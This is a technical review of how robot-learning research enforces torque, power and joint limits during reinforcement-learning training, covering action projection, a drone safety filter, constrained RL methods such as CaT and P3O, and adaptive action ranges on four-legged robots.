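Researchers have also proposed more elaborate ways to train a policy whose actions must obey a limit. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 algorithms on four simulated robots: a reaching arm, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". The constraints included caps on the joints' combined mechanical power and on weighted sums of squared torques. Each algorithm ran with ten random seeds.

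A simple baseline that puts the projection in the environment and trains the critic on the policy's raw outputs did well. Some earlier studies used a weaker baseline, which trained the critic only on projected actions but then used it to evaluate raw outputs it had not been trained on. On the walker with limits on power and torque, the weaker baseline scored 856 with TD3. Training the critic on the raw outputs raised the score to 3,959, and adding a penalty for breaking the constraint raised it to 4,102. Kasaura and colleagues recommend the simple method as a first choice with SAC, an algorithm that rewards the policy for varying its actions. With the penalty, the SAC version scored 4,127 on the same task.

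Training was much slower with the projection built into the policy, because the algorithm had to solve an optimisation problem for every example in a batch and calculate how the solution would change. The simple baseline solves the problem only when the robot acts. On the three larger robots, the built-in projection was too slow for the usual batch sizes of 100 or 256 examples, so Kasaura and colleagues tested it with 16. With batches of 16, it scored 7,306 on the half-cheetah with a penalty, compared with 6,787 for the TD3 baseline with a penalty and 8,059 for the SAC baseline without one.

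Other methods do not require the safe action to be the closest one. Radial squashing, which Kasaura and colleagues introduced, draws a line from the centre of the safe set through the raw output and uses the tanh function to compress all outputs on that line into the set. In the two-motor example, with zero current as the centre, outputs of 0.8 and 1.2 for both motors become about 0.46 and 0.49. They stay distinct, as they do when tanh rescales a single joint's target. Radial squashing did well on most tasks, but with SAC it scored −2.26 on one version of the reaching task, where the baseline scored 18.19. Kasaura and colleagues could not explain the failure.

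In the reaching task, making the power limit ten times tighter did not measurably reduce the SAC baseline's performance. The arm scored 18.61 with no added constraint, 18.51 with a limit of 3.0 and 18.78 with a limit of 0.3, and these differences are within the uncertainty of the averages. Adding the penalty under the 0.3 limit, however, lowered the score to 15.82.

The benchmark compares ways of learning under a fixed limit and does not include a robot trained with penalties alone. Its constraints apply to one action at a time and do not account for whether the robot could still brake. For each run, Kasaura and colleagues scored the best network found during training, which hides some of the instability an engineer would encounter.

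### Training a drone with a safety filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combined a predictive filter with a penalty on the filter's corrections. The filter uses a model of the drone to predict its motion over the next 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, with an allowance for errors in the model. It then searches for the smallest change to the command that keeps the drone within its limits and leaves it in a region where a simple backup controller can keep it safe.

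In the modified training, the filter corrected every action, the reward included a penalty on the squared size of the correction, and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe path. The PPO algorithm learned from the uncorrected actions, so the filter was part of the environment.

A simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone, had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% smaller than the path, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking them. The comparison policies were trained without the filter, with either no penalty or a fixed penalty for each step outside the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. A perfect score was 250.

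| Training | Steps with a violation in training | Score with the filter on | Score with the filter off | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 | 13.5 ms |

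Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a violation penalty of 0.1 was the most effective of those they tried. With a penalty of 1, the policy broke a limit on 74.5% of training steps, and with larger penalties it did not converge. The filter did far better, with a violation rate of 0.22%. These violations occurred because they had softened the limits on the drone's state so that the filter could always find a solution, even one that slightly exceeded the limits. None of the policies broke a limit in the final tests with the filter on.

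The best policy trained with the filter had a final score only 2% higher than the best one trained without it, a difference of 3.8 points when scores varied by about 14. The filter had a clearer effect on the speed of learning. The fastest version without a filter needed about seven times as many training steps as the fastest version with one for each to reach 80% of its own final score, and 1.8 times as many to reach a score of 200.

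Each of those steps took about five times as long to compute. Measured in computing time, the version with the filter therefore reached 80% of its final score somewhat sooner but took nearly three times as long to reach 200. Using fewer steps matters more on a real robot, where a training step takes as long as the movement itself and each violation risks a crash. The filter also added proportionally less computing time when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a more detailed simulator, in which steps without the filter were only 13% faster.

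They then tested policies trained in that simulator by flying each one five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. A policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, one trained with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and the best one trained with the filter scored 316.1. On this simpler task, training with an ordinary penalty and adding the filter only in flight worked almost as well as training with the filter. During training, however, the policy with the ordinary penalty broke a limit on 14.3% of steps, compared with 2.7% for the most cautious version trained with the filter.

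The guarantee was also weaker on the real drone. The filter's allowance for model error should cover the largest error, but because a few errors were exceptionally large, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set it to the average plus three standard deviations. This came to 0.0515, while the largest measured error was 0.1267.

### When a constraint weakens a penalty

Penalties can undermine some other methods of enforcing a constraint. Certain training methods multiply the reward by 1 − δ, where δ is zero inside the limits and grows towards 1 as the robot exceeds them. This reduces a positive reward, but it also brings a negative one closer to zero. If a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 1.5 for motor power, the total is −0.5. A violation that raises δ to 0.8 changes the total to −0.1, so the robot scores more by breaking the limit.

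*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes this conflict and avoids it by replacing the penalties with positive rewards for low power and smooth commands, so a violation can only lower the score. A safety filter does not scale the reward this way, so penalizing its corrections does not cause the same problem.

### Removing the filter

The policy trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 lost about 85% of its score when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. It had learned to control the drone and the filter together, and some of its commands worked only after the filter corrected them. With a penalty of 0.1, the score fell further, to 11.2. With a penalty of 10, the average score did not change, but the variation between tests rose from 14 to 50 points, so some flights still depended on the filter.

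Adding a filter only after training also reduced performance, from 222.1 to 200.2 for the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty. That policy's commands became jerky because the filter repeatedly stopped it from crossing the limits. Training with the filter and a correction penalty of 10 cut the rate of change of the commands by more than three quarters.

Without the filter, every policy broke the drone's limits, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations. If a filter fails on a real robot, the software should therefore hand control to a backup controller instead of sending the policy's raw commands to the motors.

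## Physical limits enforced as constraints during training

In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies a physical limit, such as a maximum torque, and the training algorithm determines how strongly to push the policy away from it. This training constraint shapes the policy, but nothing enforces it once the robot runs.

### The constrained problem

For each limit, the engineer defines a cost, a number that the training program computes at every step, and a ceiling d on the discounted sum of that cost. The algorithm then searches for the policy that solves this problem:

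maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

while keeping the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … at or below d

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. No engineer would know a sensible ceiling for a discounted sum, so training programs usually calculate it from an average per step, D:

d = D ÷ (1 − γ)

*LOCU* (2026), which trains simulated walking robots under several constraints at once, uses this rule. If the cost is 1 on every step that breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, an engineer who accepts violations on 2.5% of steps sets D to 0.025, which gives d = 2.5 at γ = 0.99.

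### A limit on the average and a limit at every step

The choice of cost determines what the constraint protects. The robot in the earlier example can stand, walk or run, for rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and gear impacts of 0, 1 and 2, and its gears can take an impact of 1. If the constraint limits the average impact to 1, the best policy runs half the time and stands the other half. This policy meets the constraint and earns an average reward of 1.5, compared with 1 for walking, but every running step overloads the gears. If the cost instead counts the steps with an impact above 1, and the limit is zero, the best policy is to walk all the time.

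*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds of constraint. It limits the average for quantities such as the speed at which a foot slides on the ground, which can't always be zero on a slippery surface. For joint angles, speeds and torques, it limits the share of violations to 0.025, because a policy that explores at random can hardly achieve the ideal of zero.

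That figure is less strict than it looks. On a robot with twelve joints, each joint outside its range adds one twelfth to the cost, so a single joint could exceed its torque limit on 30% of steps if the other eleven never did. The cost also doesn't depend on the size of the violation, so a torque 1% above the limit adds as much as one at double the limit.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a budget for the total cost suits quantities such as fuel, where using less now leaves more for later. Torque can't be saved in this way, because an hour under a light load doesn't help a gear survive a later overload.

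### Multipliers, barriers and hinges

One way to solve the constrained problem is to use the self-adjusting penalty weight described earlier, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

new weight = the larger of 0 and old weight + step size × (measured cost − d)

Kim and colleagues note that such methods mostly satisfy the constraints by the end of training, but that training is often unstable and depends on settings such as the starting weights.

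They use a logarithmic barrier instead, which adds this term to the objective for each constraint:

log(d − cost) ÷ t

The pressure on the policy is 1 ÷ (t × remaining room). With t = 100, it rises from 0.01 when the cost is 1 unit below the ceiling to 1 when the cost is 0.01 below. The logarithm is undefined when the cost is above the ceiling, as an untrained policy's usually is, so Kim and colleagues temporarily raise the ceiling to the policy's current cost plus 2% of d. With d = 2.5, a policy with a cost of 40 gets a ceiling of 40.05, and this temporary ceiling falls with the cost until it reaches the real one.

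A third method, P3O, uses a hinge penalty, which is zero below the ceiling and grows in proportion to the excess above it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a finite penalty factor is enough to make this problem equivalent to the constrained one. According to *CSPO* (2026), the factor must be at least as large as the largest ideal Lagrange multiplier. Engineers don't know the multipliers in advance, so choosing the factor still takes some guesswork.

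The hinge penalty is zero inside the limit, so it gives the policy no incentive to keep a margin. When Kim and colleagues trained Raibo, a four-legged robot, in simulation, the share of joint angles outside their range settled exactly at the permitted 0.025 with P3O and at 0.015 with the barrier. The barrier's steepness, set by t, still needs some care. At t = 1,000 the policy violated some constraints, and at t = 10 it kept such wide margins that it followed speed commands less well.

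### Three rewards and eleven constraints

Kim and colleagues used constraints to train seven simulated robots with masses from 11 to 135 kg: six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas. The reward had only three terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints set the other requirements, including joint limits, body contact, foot slip and gait rhythm. All seven policies satisfied all their constraints in simulation.

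Kim and colleagues changed only one of the three reward coefficients between robots, raising the torque coefficient from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah. They therefore claim that constraints leave a single reward coefficient to tune. That is true of the reward, but they also adjusted some of the constraints, which are at least in physical units. Smaller robots got different limits on foot height and body height, and Atlas got a higher limit on foot slip. They chose the range of Atlas's hip joints from online videos of the robot walking.

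The torque and speed limits came automatically from each robot's description file. That saves work, but such files leave out the torque-speed envelope.

The policies also still satisfied every constraint when Kim and colleagues doubled the reward's torque coefficient in one test and its smoothness coefficient in another, whereas a fixed penalty can fail after such a change.

Two training programs, one with constraints and one with twelve reward terms and no constraints, were tuned on the robot Raibo and then applied to ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy. Only the torque coefficient changed, adjusting automatically to the robot's mass. The policy trained with constraints followed commands about as well as it had on Raibo. The policy trained with rewards alone followed commands poorly and held the robot's legs far from their normal posture, because the penalty that had kept Raibo's posture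 normal was too weak on the heavier robot. This is good evidence that constraints transfer more easily than rewards, though it comes from only one pair of robots.

On Raibo, the program trained with rewards alone had a lower tracking error than the one trained with constraints, 0.359 against 0.498. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the tracking reward. When they trained the constrained program with the other program's exponential reward and new coefficients, its error fell to 0.367.

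Kim and colleagues also describe how an engineer might fix a robot that scrapes its body on the ground, slips and ignores the desired gait. This took nine rounds of training with penalties and three with constraints, one for each problem. With penalties, the engineer had to raise the weight for body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000, and raised the weight for slipping too far and had to lower it. The penalty that finally fixed the gait made the slipping slightly worse. Kim and colleagues wrote both scenarios, and an engineer with a better first guess would have needed fewer than nine rounds with penalties.

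Kim and colleagues analyzed about 25 minutes of sensor data from the real Raibo walking outdoors on a hiking route and a campus route. The costs were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque, all well below 0.025. Each joint counts for a twelfth of the cost, so a torque cost of 0.002 means that at least one joint exceeded its limit on 0.2% to 2.4% of steps. At 100 decisions a second, that is 300 to 3,600 steps in 25 minutes.

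### Constraints as Terminations

Barriers and hinges require estimates of each constraint's future cost as well as the future reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* argues that this requires one additional value function per constraint and makes training less stable as constraints are added. Kim and colleagues used one network to estimate all the costs, which cut the computing time of this part from 0.56 to 0.23 seconds for ten constraints.

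Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, avoid the additional estimates altogether. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, treats each violation as a chance that the robot's future reward ends there. The simulation itself carries on, and the robot can recover. Only the credit shrinks. The training program does the following after each batch of simulated steps:

1. It computes the violation of every constraint at every step. For a 3 Nm torque limit, the violation is the absolute torque minus 3, or zero if the torque is below the limit.
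2. It updates a running maximum for each constraint, which blends the old value with the largest violation in the new batch.
3. It divides each violation by its running maximum, caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by a maximum probability that the engineer has chosen for that constraint.
4. It takes the largest of these products as the termination probability of that step, δ.
5. It multiplies the reward of that step and everything after it by 1 − δ, then runs the usual PPO update.

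Suppose a joint applies 4 Nm, the running maximum is 2 Nm and the maximum probability is 0.25. The violation is 1 Nm, half the running maximum, so

δ = 0.25 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.125

The robot keeps 87.5% of its reward from that step on. After ten such steps it keeps 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%.

The running maximum keeps δ from shrinking along with the violations as the policy improves. Once the largest violations have shrunk to 0.2 Nm, an excess of 0.1 Nm again gives a δ of 0.125. However, if one joint exceeds its limit by 20 Nm early in training, the running maximum may rise so far that an excess of 1 Nm gives only 0.0125. In a later project, the same group took the square root of each violation first, which in this case raises δ to about 0.056.

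δ depends only on the largest product, so a second violation at the same moment changes δ only if its product is larger. This lets the method handle more than 60 constraint terms without grouping them, but it also means one bad violation can hide others.

### Reward size as a hidden weight

Milosevic and colleagues show that methods of this type maximise the reward a robot collects before a random stop, which every violation makes more likely. This explains why the pressure to avoid violations adjusts to some changes in the reward and not to others. A robot that earns 1 point per step at γ = 0.99 has an expected return of 100 points, so a violation with δ = 0.125 lowers that return by 12.5 points. If the engineer doubles every reward, both this loss and anything the robot could gain from the violation double, so the balance stays the same.

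Adding a constant to the reward, by contrast, makes the policy more cautious. With 1 additional point per step, the loss also rises to 25 points, while the gain from using more torque stays the same. In ordinary training without terminations, such a constant has no effect on the best policy. An engineer using CaT therefore states the limit in newton-metres, but the maximum probability and the general level of the reward still affect how strictly the policy respects it.

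The method also gives no control over the total cost. Milosevic and colleagues give a small example in which the chance of surviving stays fixed while the total cost grows without bound. A designer with a limit on total cost, such as a daily energy allowance, should use a method that adds up the cost.

### Soft and hard constraints

Chane-Sane and colleagues divide their constraints into "hard" and "soft". The hard constraints cover contact of the knees or body with the ground and foot forces above 50 newtons, and they have a maximum probability of 1. For the soft constraints, the maximum probability rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore at first and the constraints are enforced more strictly later.

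Here, "hard" means that a collision during training ends all future reward with certainty. It doesn't mean, as an engineer used to motor drives might assume, that software clips a command or that a collision cannot happen. A foot force slightly above 50 newtons doesn't even make termination certain, because the probability still depends on how the excess compares with the running maximum. The limits on joint torque, speed and acceleration, which protect the motors and gears, are all soft.

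Treating every constraint as hard prevented learning in an experiment by Chane-Sane and colleagues. They trained a simulated Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, to walk on flat ground, and measured the share of time in which any joint exceeded 3 Nm. With CaT, the robot received a reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. With N-P3O, a version of P3O adapted for legged robots, it received 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. It received no reward under two stricter schemes, one that ended all future reward at any violation and another that set every maximum termination probability to 1. An untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so under these schemes it probably had no reward to learn from.

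CaT's lead over N-P3O is less certain than its lead over the strict schemes. Chane-Sane and colleagues implemented N-P3O themselves and had to turn two of its gait constraints into rewards to make it converge. They stopped both methods after 2,000 rounds of training and suggest that CaT may simply learn faster. Kim and colleagues' P3O policy for Raibo almost never exceeded the robot's torque limits, although those limits came from the robot's description file and may have been easier to respect. CaT did worse than two smoothness penalties in the humanoid comparison described earlier.

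### Tests on Solo-12

The trained policies then ran on a real Solo-12 without further learning. A motion-capture system tracked the robot and supplied the height of the ground around it. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained four policies with each method and gave each policy ten attempts at each obstacle.

| Training | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Average success | Time with a torque above 3 Nm |
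|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaT, speed tracking as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| CaT, speed tracking as a constraint | 97.5% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| CaT, gait style enforced everywhere | 50.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

With speed tracking as a reward, the robot exceeded 3 Nm for about 0.3 seconds per minute, the same rate as in the simulated test on flat ground, but it often would not climb the stairs sideways. When Chane-Sane and colleagues made speed tracking a constraint as well, the robot climbed them twice as often but spent more than three times as long above the torque limit. They suspect that this policy explores unsafe behavior more readily to fulfil the task. The formula may also contribute, because a robot stuck at the foot of the stairs already has a high δ for being too slow, and a torque violation may not raise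 it further.

The last row shows how an unsuitable constraint can do harm. The first two versions applied limits on body tilt and other aspects of style only on flat ground. Enforcing these limits everywhere kept the robot from tilting its body to climb and made it use excessive torque more often. *LoComposition* (2026) avoids the problem by using constraints only for the robot's operating limits and shaping the gait with an energy term.

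*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a Solo-12 robot with a depth camera. The real robot climbed a 40 cm step, one and a half times its height, in 85% of attempts, jumped a 35 cm gap in 70% and crawled under obstacles in 100%. In successful simulated runs, the two front left joints examined exceeded their torque limits less than 4% of the time on most levels. Without the constraints in the second stage of training, the robot got further but exceeded its limits far more often.

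The hardware tests also exposed a missing constraint on battery current. The policy stayed within the motors' limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, and the team believes this damaged them. Constraints and fixed limits both protect only the quantities that engineers specify.

### Tests on the two-legged Bolt

A two-legged robot has less room for error. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) used CaT to train Bolt, which has three motors per leg, no arms and pointed feet. The constraints limited joint torque, speed and acceleration, foot force, posture and the number of feet on the ground.

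The real Bolt walked forwards at a speed of 0.54 on a scale that adjusts for leg length, where a typical human walk is about 0.5. It stayed upright when someone pulled away the carpet it was walking on. The researchers pushed it more than 300 times, increasing the force until it fell, to map the strongest push it could withstand from each direction. A second policy, with a different constraint on foot contacts, made more than 50 jumps in a row. Bolt drifted from its commanded speed, especially at higher speeds, because it has no sensor to measure its speed over the ground.

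These results show that a policy trained under torque and speed limits can still balance a very unstable robot. They are weaker evidence that the limits held. Roux and colleagues don't report how often the real robot exceeded its torque limits. They found an average ground force of 90% of Bolt's weight and conclude that the constraint on foot force held in practice, but an average can't confirm this because the constraint applies to the force at each moment. A short, hard impact at every step could exceed the limit without raising the average much.

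Transfer from simulation also depended on an accurate model of joint friction, which the constraints did not cover. Without one, the real robot collapsed as soon as it started. A policy that fails this way is unlikely to respect the torque limits it learned in simulation.

### No enforcement once the robot runs

The barrier, the running maximum and δ act only during training, as a reward penalty does. With the real Solo-12's gain of 4 Nm per radian, a target 1 radian away from a resting joint produces a torque command of 4 Nm, and nothing in CaT prevents the trained network from outputting such a target.

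CaT may also discourage violations least where they are most likely. It penalizes a violation by removing a share of the robot's expected future reward, which is already small when the robot is about to fall. If a burst of torque might prevent the fall, the policy can gain much more reward by exceeding the limit, with almost no penalty. This may be the right choice for the robot as a whole, but the constraint then does not protect the gearbox.

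Milosevic and colleagues note that their method discourages unsafe actions but does not prohibit them. For applications that require certainty, they recommend adding a mechanism such as projection or using one instead.

An engineer can't change a training constraint after training. The 3 Nm limit is not an input to Solo-12's network, so lowering it to 2.5 Nm means training a new policy, whereas with a clipping rule the engineer would only have to change one number. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) applies its constraints through an optimisation step, so engineers can use different settings in training and on the running robot.

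A simpler option is to train with constraints and also clip the torque. On the obstacle course, a 3 Nm clip would have acted only about 0.5% of the time on the policy with speed tracking as a reward, so the robot's ordinary walking would hardly change. But those moments probably include hard climbs and near-falls, and Chane-Sane and colleagues did not test whether the robot would stay upright with the torque clipped.

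## Tight, loose and growing limits for a robot learning to walk

Most of the training constraints described so far keep the same physical bound throughout training. A robot that learns to walk on its own hardware may need a tight limit in its first minutes, when its commands are random, and a looser one once it has a gait. Two experiments on four-legged robots, a year apart, examined this choice directly.

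### Learning to walk inside a narrow range

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained an A1, a robot from the same maker as the Go1, to walk from scratch without simulated practice. As on the Go1, the policy set a target angle for each joint 20 times a second. The target had to stay within 0.2 radians (11 degrees) of the default pose for the joint that swings the leg sideways, and within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) for the leg's other two joints.

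For the first minute, the robot took 1,000 actions drawn at random from this range, so the range alone determined how violent they were. After that, the training program updated the networks between consecutive actions. In all four runs on foam tiles, the robot learned to walk within 20,000 steps, which is about 17 minutes of movement and 20 minutes of elapsed time. It began by shuffling backwards. After five minutes it inched forward, after ten it took large steps but lost its balance, and after fifteen it was using a more cautious gait that kept it upright. It also learned to walk on a foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail, in about 20 minutes each.

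The narrow range seems to have been essential. In simulations with ten random seeds, the robot reached the target speed with the narrow range but made no progress with its joints' full range. The centre of the range mattered too. After early trials on the real robot, the researchers bent the default pose further, from 0.7 to 0.9 radians at the thigh and from 1.4 to 1.8 at the knee, because the robot then failed less often. For a leg with two segments of equal length, this lowers the hip by almost a fifth, which probably makes the robot harder to tip over.

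The reward did little to protect the hardware because it had no term for torque or smoothness. It gave 1 point for any speed between the target and twice the target, gave less outside that range, and subtracted a small penalty for turning. Protection therefore depended on the action range and the damping in the PD controller. Damping also had to be moderate. In simulation, a damping gain of 1 made the robot unstable and a gain of 20 kept it from reaching the target speed, so the researchers used 10 for their other simulated comparisons.

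With this reward, a robot walking at the target speed earned nothing more by going faster, so a range too narrow for a faster gait did not lower its reward. *Grow Your Limits* reports a top speed of less than 0.1 m/s.

### A range that grows and shrinks

In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith and colleagues rewarded the robot for walking as fast as it could, which makes a narrow range costly. Their method, APRL (adaptive policy regularization), starts with a narrow range and widens it as the robot learns. The policy's outputs are scaled so that −1 and 1 correspond to each joint's physical limits. A width ε, the same for every joint, marks the outputs that the policy can use freely, from −ε to ε. The training program adjusts the policy to maximise

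estimated future reward − 10 × sum over joints of max(0, |output| − ε)

If ε is 0.45 and one output is 0.55, the second term is 10 × 0.10 = 1 point. The policy can still output 0.55 if the critic predicts a gain of more than 1 point, and the robot then executes the command, so the range is not a fixed limit.

APRL also differs from an ordinary reward penalty by putting the penalty in the policy's training objective. It computes this penalty directly from the policy's output, so unlike a reward penalty, it can discourage a command the robot has never tried. Another likely advantage is that changing ε leaves the rewards stored from earlier steps valid, so the critic doesn't have to relearn them.

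At each step, the program does the following:

1. It records what the robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. It widens the range slightly, on a straight line towards a final width.
3. It compares the new sensor readings with the prediction of a dynamics model, a further network trained on the robot's own data.
4. If the squared prediction error reaches a threshold, it cuts the range to 0.9 times its current width, and growth starts again from there.
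5. It updates the critic, the dynamics model and the policy several times on stored data.
6. After a set number of updates, it replaces all three networks with untrained ones but keeps the stored data.

The prediction error measures how familiar the situation is. On ground like that in the training data, the model predicts well and the range keeps growing. On ice or with a damaged leg, the predictions fail and the range shrinks. Smith and colleagues chose this measure partly because it also favors predictable movements.

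The sixth step resets the networks because a program that updates them many times per step can overfit them to the earliest data, after which they learn little from new data. New networks can learn again, but they control the robot poorly at first, and the narrow range limits what they do during that time. In the pseudocode, a network reset also returns the range to the width from which it last began to grow. On the real robot, such a reset caused the walking speed to dip at 40,000 steps.

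### A numerical run

An example command in the published code, *APRL*, grows the range from 0.35 to 0.6 over 30,000 steps, with an error threshold of 1.5. Its penalty weight appears to be 12 instead of 10. Suppose the robot learns undisturbed for ten minutes and then slips, producing one prediction error of 1.8.

| Time | Event | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Growth begins | 0.350 |
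| 10 minutes (12,000 steps) | Growth is 40% complete | 0.450 |
| Next step | Error of 1.8 exceeds the threshold | 0.405 |
| About 6 minutes later | Growth has made up the loss | 0.450 |

A single surprising step therefore undoes about six minutes of growth. The paper describes the growth as a constant increment, but in the pseudocode the program spreads the remaining distance over another 30,000 steps. After the cut in this example, the range grows 22% more slowly.

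Surprises in quick succession have a much larger effect. Ten in a row, over half a second, reduce the width from 0.45 to 0.157, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. The range then takes more than 16 minutes to recover. The pseudocode sets no minimum width, so in principle a long run of errors could leave the robot with almost no free movement.

Prediction error is also an imperfect guide to danger. A gait that hammers the gear teeth the same way at every step is easy to predict, so the range keeps growing while the gears wear. Soft, harmless ground may raise the error and shrink the range. Unlike Kiemel and Kröger's moving range, this range doesn't depend on how close a joint is to its end stop.

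### Eighty minutes on the Go1

Smith and colleagues trained a Go1 on flat foam tiles for 80,000 steps, or roughly 80 minutes, once with APRL and once with the fixed narrow range of *A Walk in the Park*. The robot had to walk as fast as possible without falling, and a camera on its neck measured its speed. A body tilt of more than 30 degrees counted as a fall. The reward also penalized fast rotation and abrupt changes in torque.

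With the narrow range, the robot levelled off at an average of 0.44 m/s. With APRL, it reached an average of 0.62 m/s, which is 41% faster. Without either restriction, it moved too violently to train. The narrow range was better at first, but the robot also started walking within minutes with APRL. Smith and colleagues think it could have gone even faster in a larger area, since at high speed it reached the edge after a few steps.

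In simulation, a robot with the narrow range levelled off at about 0.5 m/s, close to the real robot's 0.44, while robots with the full joint range did far better. Smith and colleagues conclude that the narrow range caused the plateau. The similarity between the simulated and real speeds makes other causes, such as a worn motor or poor speed measurements, less likely.

They don't explain how the range limits the speed, but a rough calculation suggests that the robot couldn't produce enough torque. When a 12 kg robot trots, two legs carry its weight, about 59 newtons each. If the thigh is 20 cm long and tilted 0.9 radians from vertical, with the foot below the hip, the knee needs about 9 Nm to hold the leg up. At the Go1's gain of 20, the target must be 0.46 radians past the actual knee angle to produce that torque. If the target can move only 0.4 radians from the default pose, the knee needs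 its whole range just to hold the robot up, leaving none for a strong push. This would fit the videos, in which the robot with the narrow range dragged and slid its feet, while the APRL robot stepped with its front legs and pushed off with its back legs, rather like a canter.

The narrow range was similar in both studies. It was wide enough for the slow target speed in the 2022 study but too tight in the other, where the reward kept rising with speed.

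The speeds deserve some caution. Smith and colleagues repeated each later test of the trained policies at least three times, but those repeats do not show how much training results vary from run to run. The published results cover speed and falls but not torque or wear, so they can't show which robot would have lasted longer.

### Mattress, ramp, grass and a frozen joint

Smith and colleagues then tested the trained policies in four conditions that were not used in training. They first tested the policies unchanged, then let the robot continue learning in each new condition for 3,000 steps, or two and a half minutes of movement, and tested it again.

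| Condition | APRL compared with the narrow range | Effect of 3,000 more steps on APRL |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-foam mattress, 5 cm thick | Finished the path almost four times as fast | Faster |
| Slippery ramp, 5 degrees | Finished about twice as fast | About the same speed |
| Outdoor grass | Finished about twice as fast | Faster |
| Right rear thigh joint frozen | Much slower before retraining | Much faster, closing the gap |

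Even before retraining, the APRL policy did better than the other policy on the three new surfaces and fell less often. It lifted the robot's feet higher, which helped on the mattress, where the other policy tried to slide.

The result reversed when one thigh joint was locked. The policy trained within the narrow range then walked much better than the APRL policy until the APRL policy had retrained. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps a gait that drags all four feet loses little when one leg stops swinging, whereas a canter depends on both back legs pushing. A policy that has learned to use more of the joints' range may also depend more on all of them working. If so, a tight limit may be better for a robot that must keep walking through a sudden fault, with no time to retrain. Heat and wear change the hardware more gradually, so a robot that keeps learning would have more time to adjust.

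The test shows that retraining can repair such a failure, but the robot has to walk badly for a while to collect the data. The risk is low for a 12 kg robot over foam, but it would not be on a staircase or beside a person.

### Which parts of the method matter

Smith and colleagues used simulation to test alternatives that would have been too rough for the real robot, with five random seeds each.

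| Version | Difference from APRL | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Full joint range from the start | Eventually far better than the narrow range, but many falls |
| Narrow range | Never widens | Fewer falls at the start, but stuck at about 0.5 m/s |
| APRL | None | Close to the unrestricted robot's final speed, with far fewer falls |
| Fixed schedule | Range grows but never shrinks | Too many falls |
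| Clipping | Outputs clipped to the same kind of moving range | Even more falls |
| Reward penalty | Squared actions penalized in the reward | High total reward, no forward movement |
| Fall prediction | A second critic learns to predict falls | Too slow to prevent early falls |

The fixed schedule shows that growing the limits gradually is not enough. It widens the range after 10,000 steps whether or not the robot can balance yet, whereas APRL delays the growth by shrinking the range when the robot still encounters surprises.

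The clipping result is the most relevant to fixed limits, because clipping keeps every command within the range. Smith and colleagues report the additional falls without explaining them. Action aliasing probably contributes, because it lets the policy's outputs stay far outside the bound. If the policy outputs 0.9 and the bound widens from 0.45 to 0.50, the robot's command also rises to 0.50, even though the policy has learned nothing that supports the larger movement. Under APRL's penalty, the outputs stay near the range unless the critic predicts a gain from leaving it, so widening the range allows larger movements but does not automatically produce them.

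The falls seem to come from clipping at a bound that moves while the policy is still learning, rather than from clipping itself. The fixed narrow range was also a hard limit on the robot's commands, and it caused few falls early in training. When the range shrinks, clipping should have an advantage over a penalty, because it reduces the next command at once, while a penalty needs further updates to change the policy. An engineer could combine the two by using a soft range that moves and a fixed torque limit outside it, but Smith and colleagues didn't test this.

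The reward-penalty comparison is less informative. The robot collected reward without walking, a familiar failure of penalties that apply to all movement. But unlike APRL's penalty, this one was part of the reward, was squared, and applied to every action instead of only those outside a range. The experiment therefore can't show that moving APRL's penalty from the policy's objective to the reward would have stopped the robot from walking. A reward penalty with a threshold might have done better.

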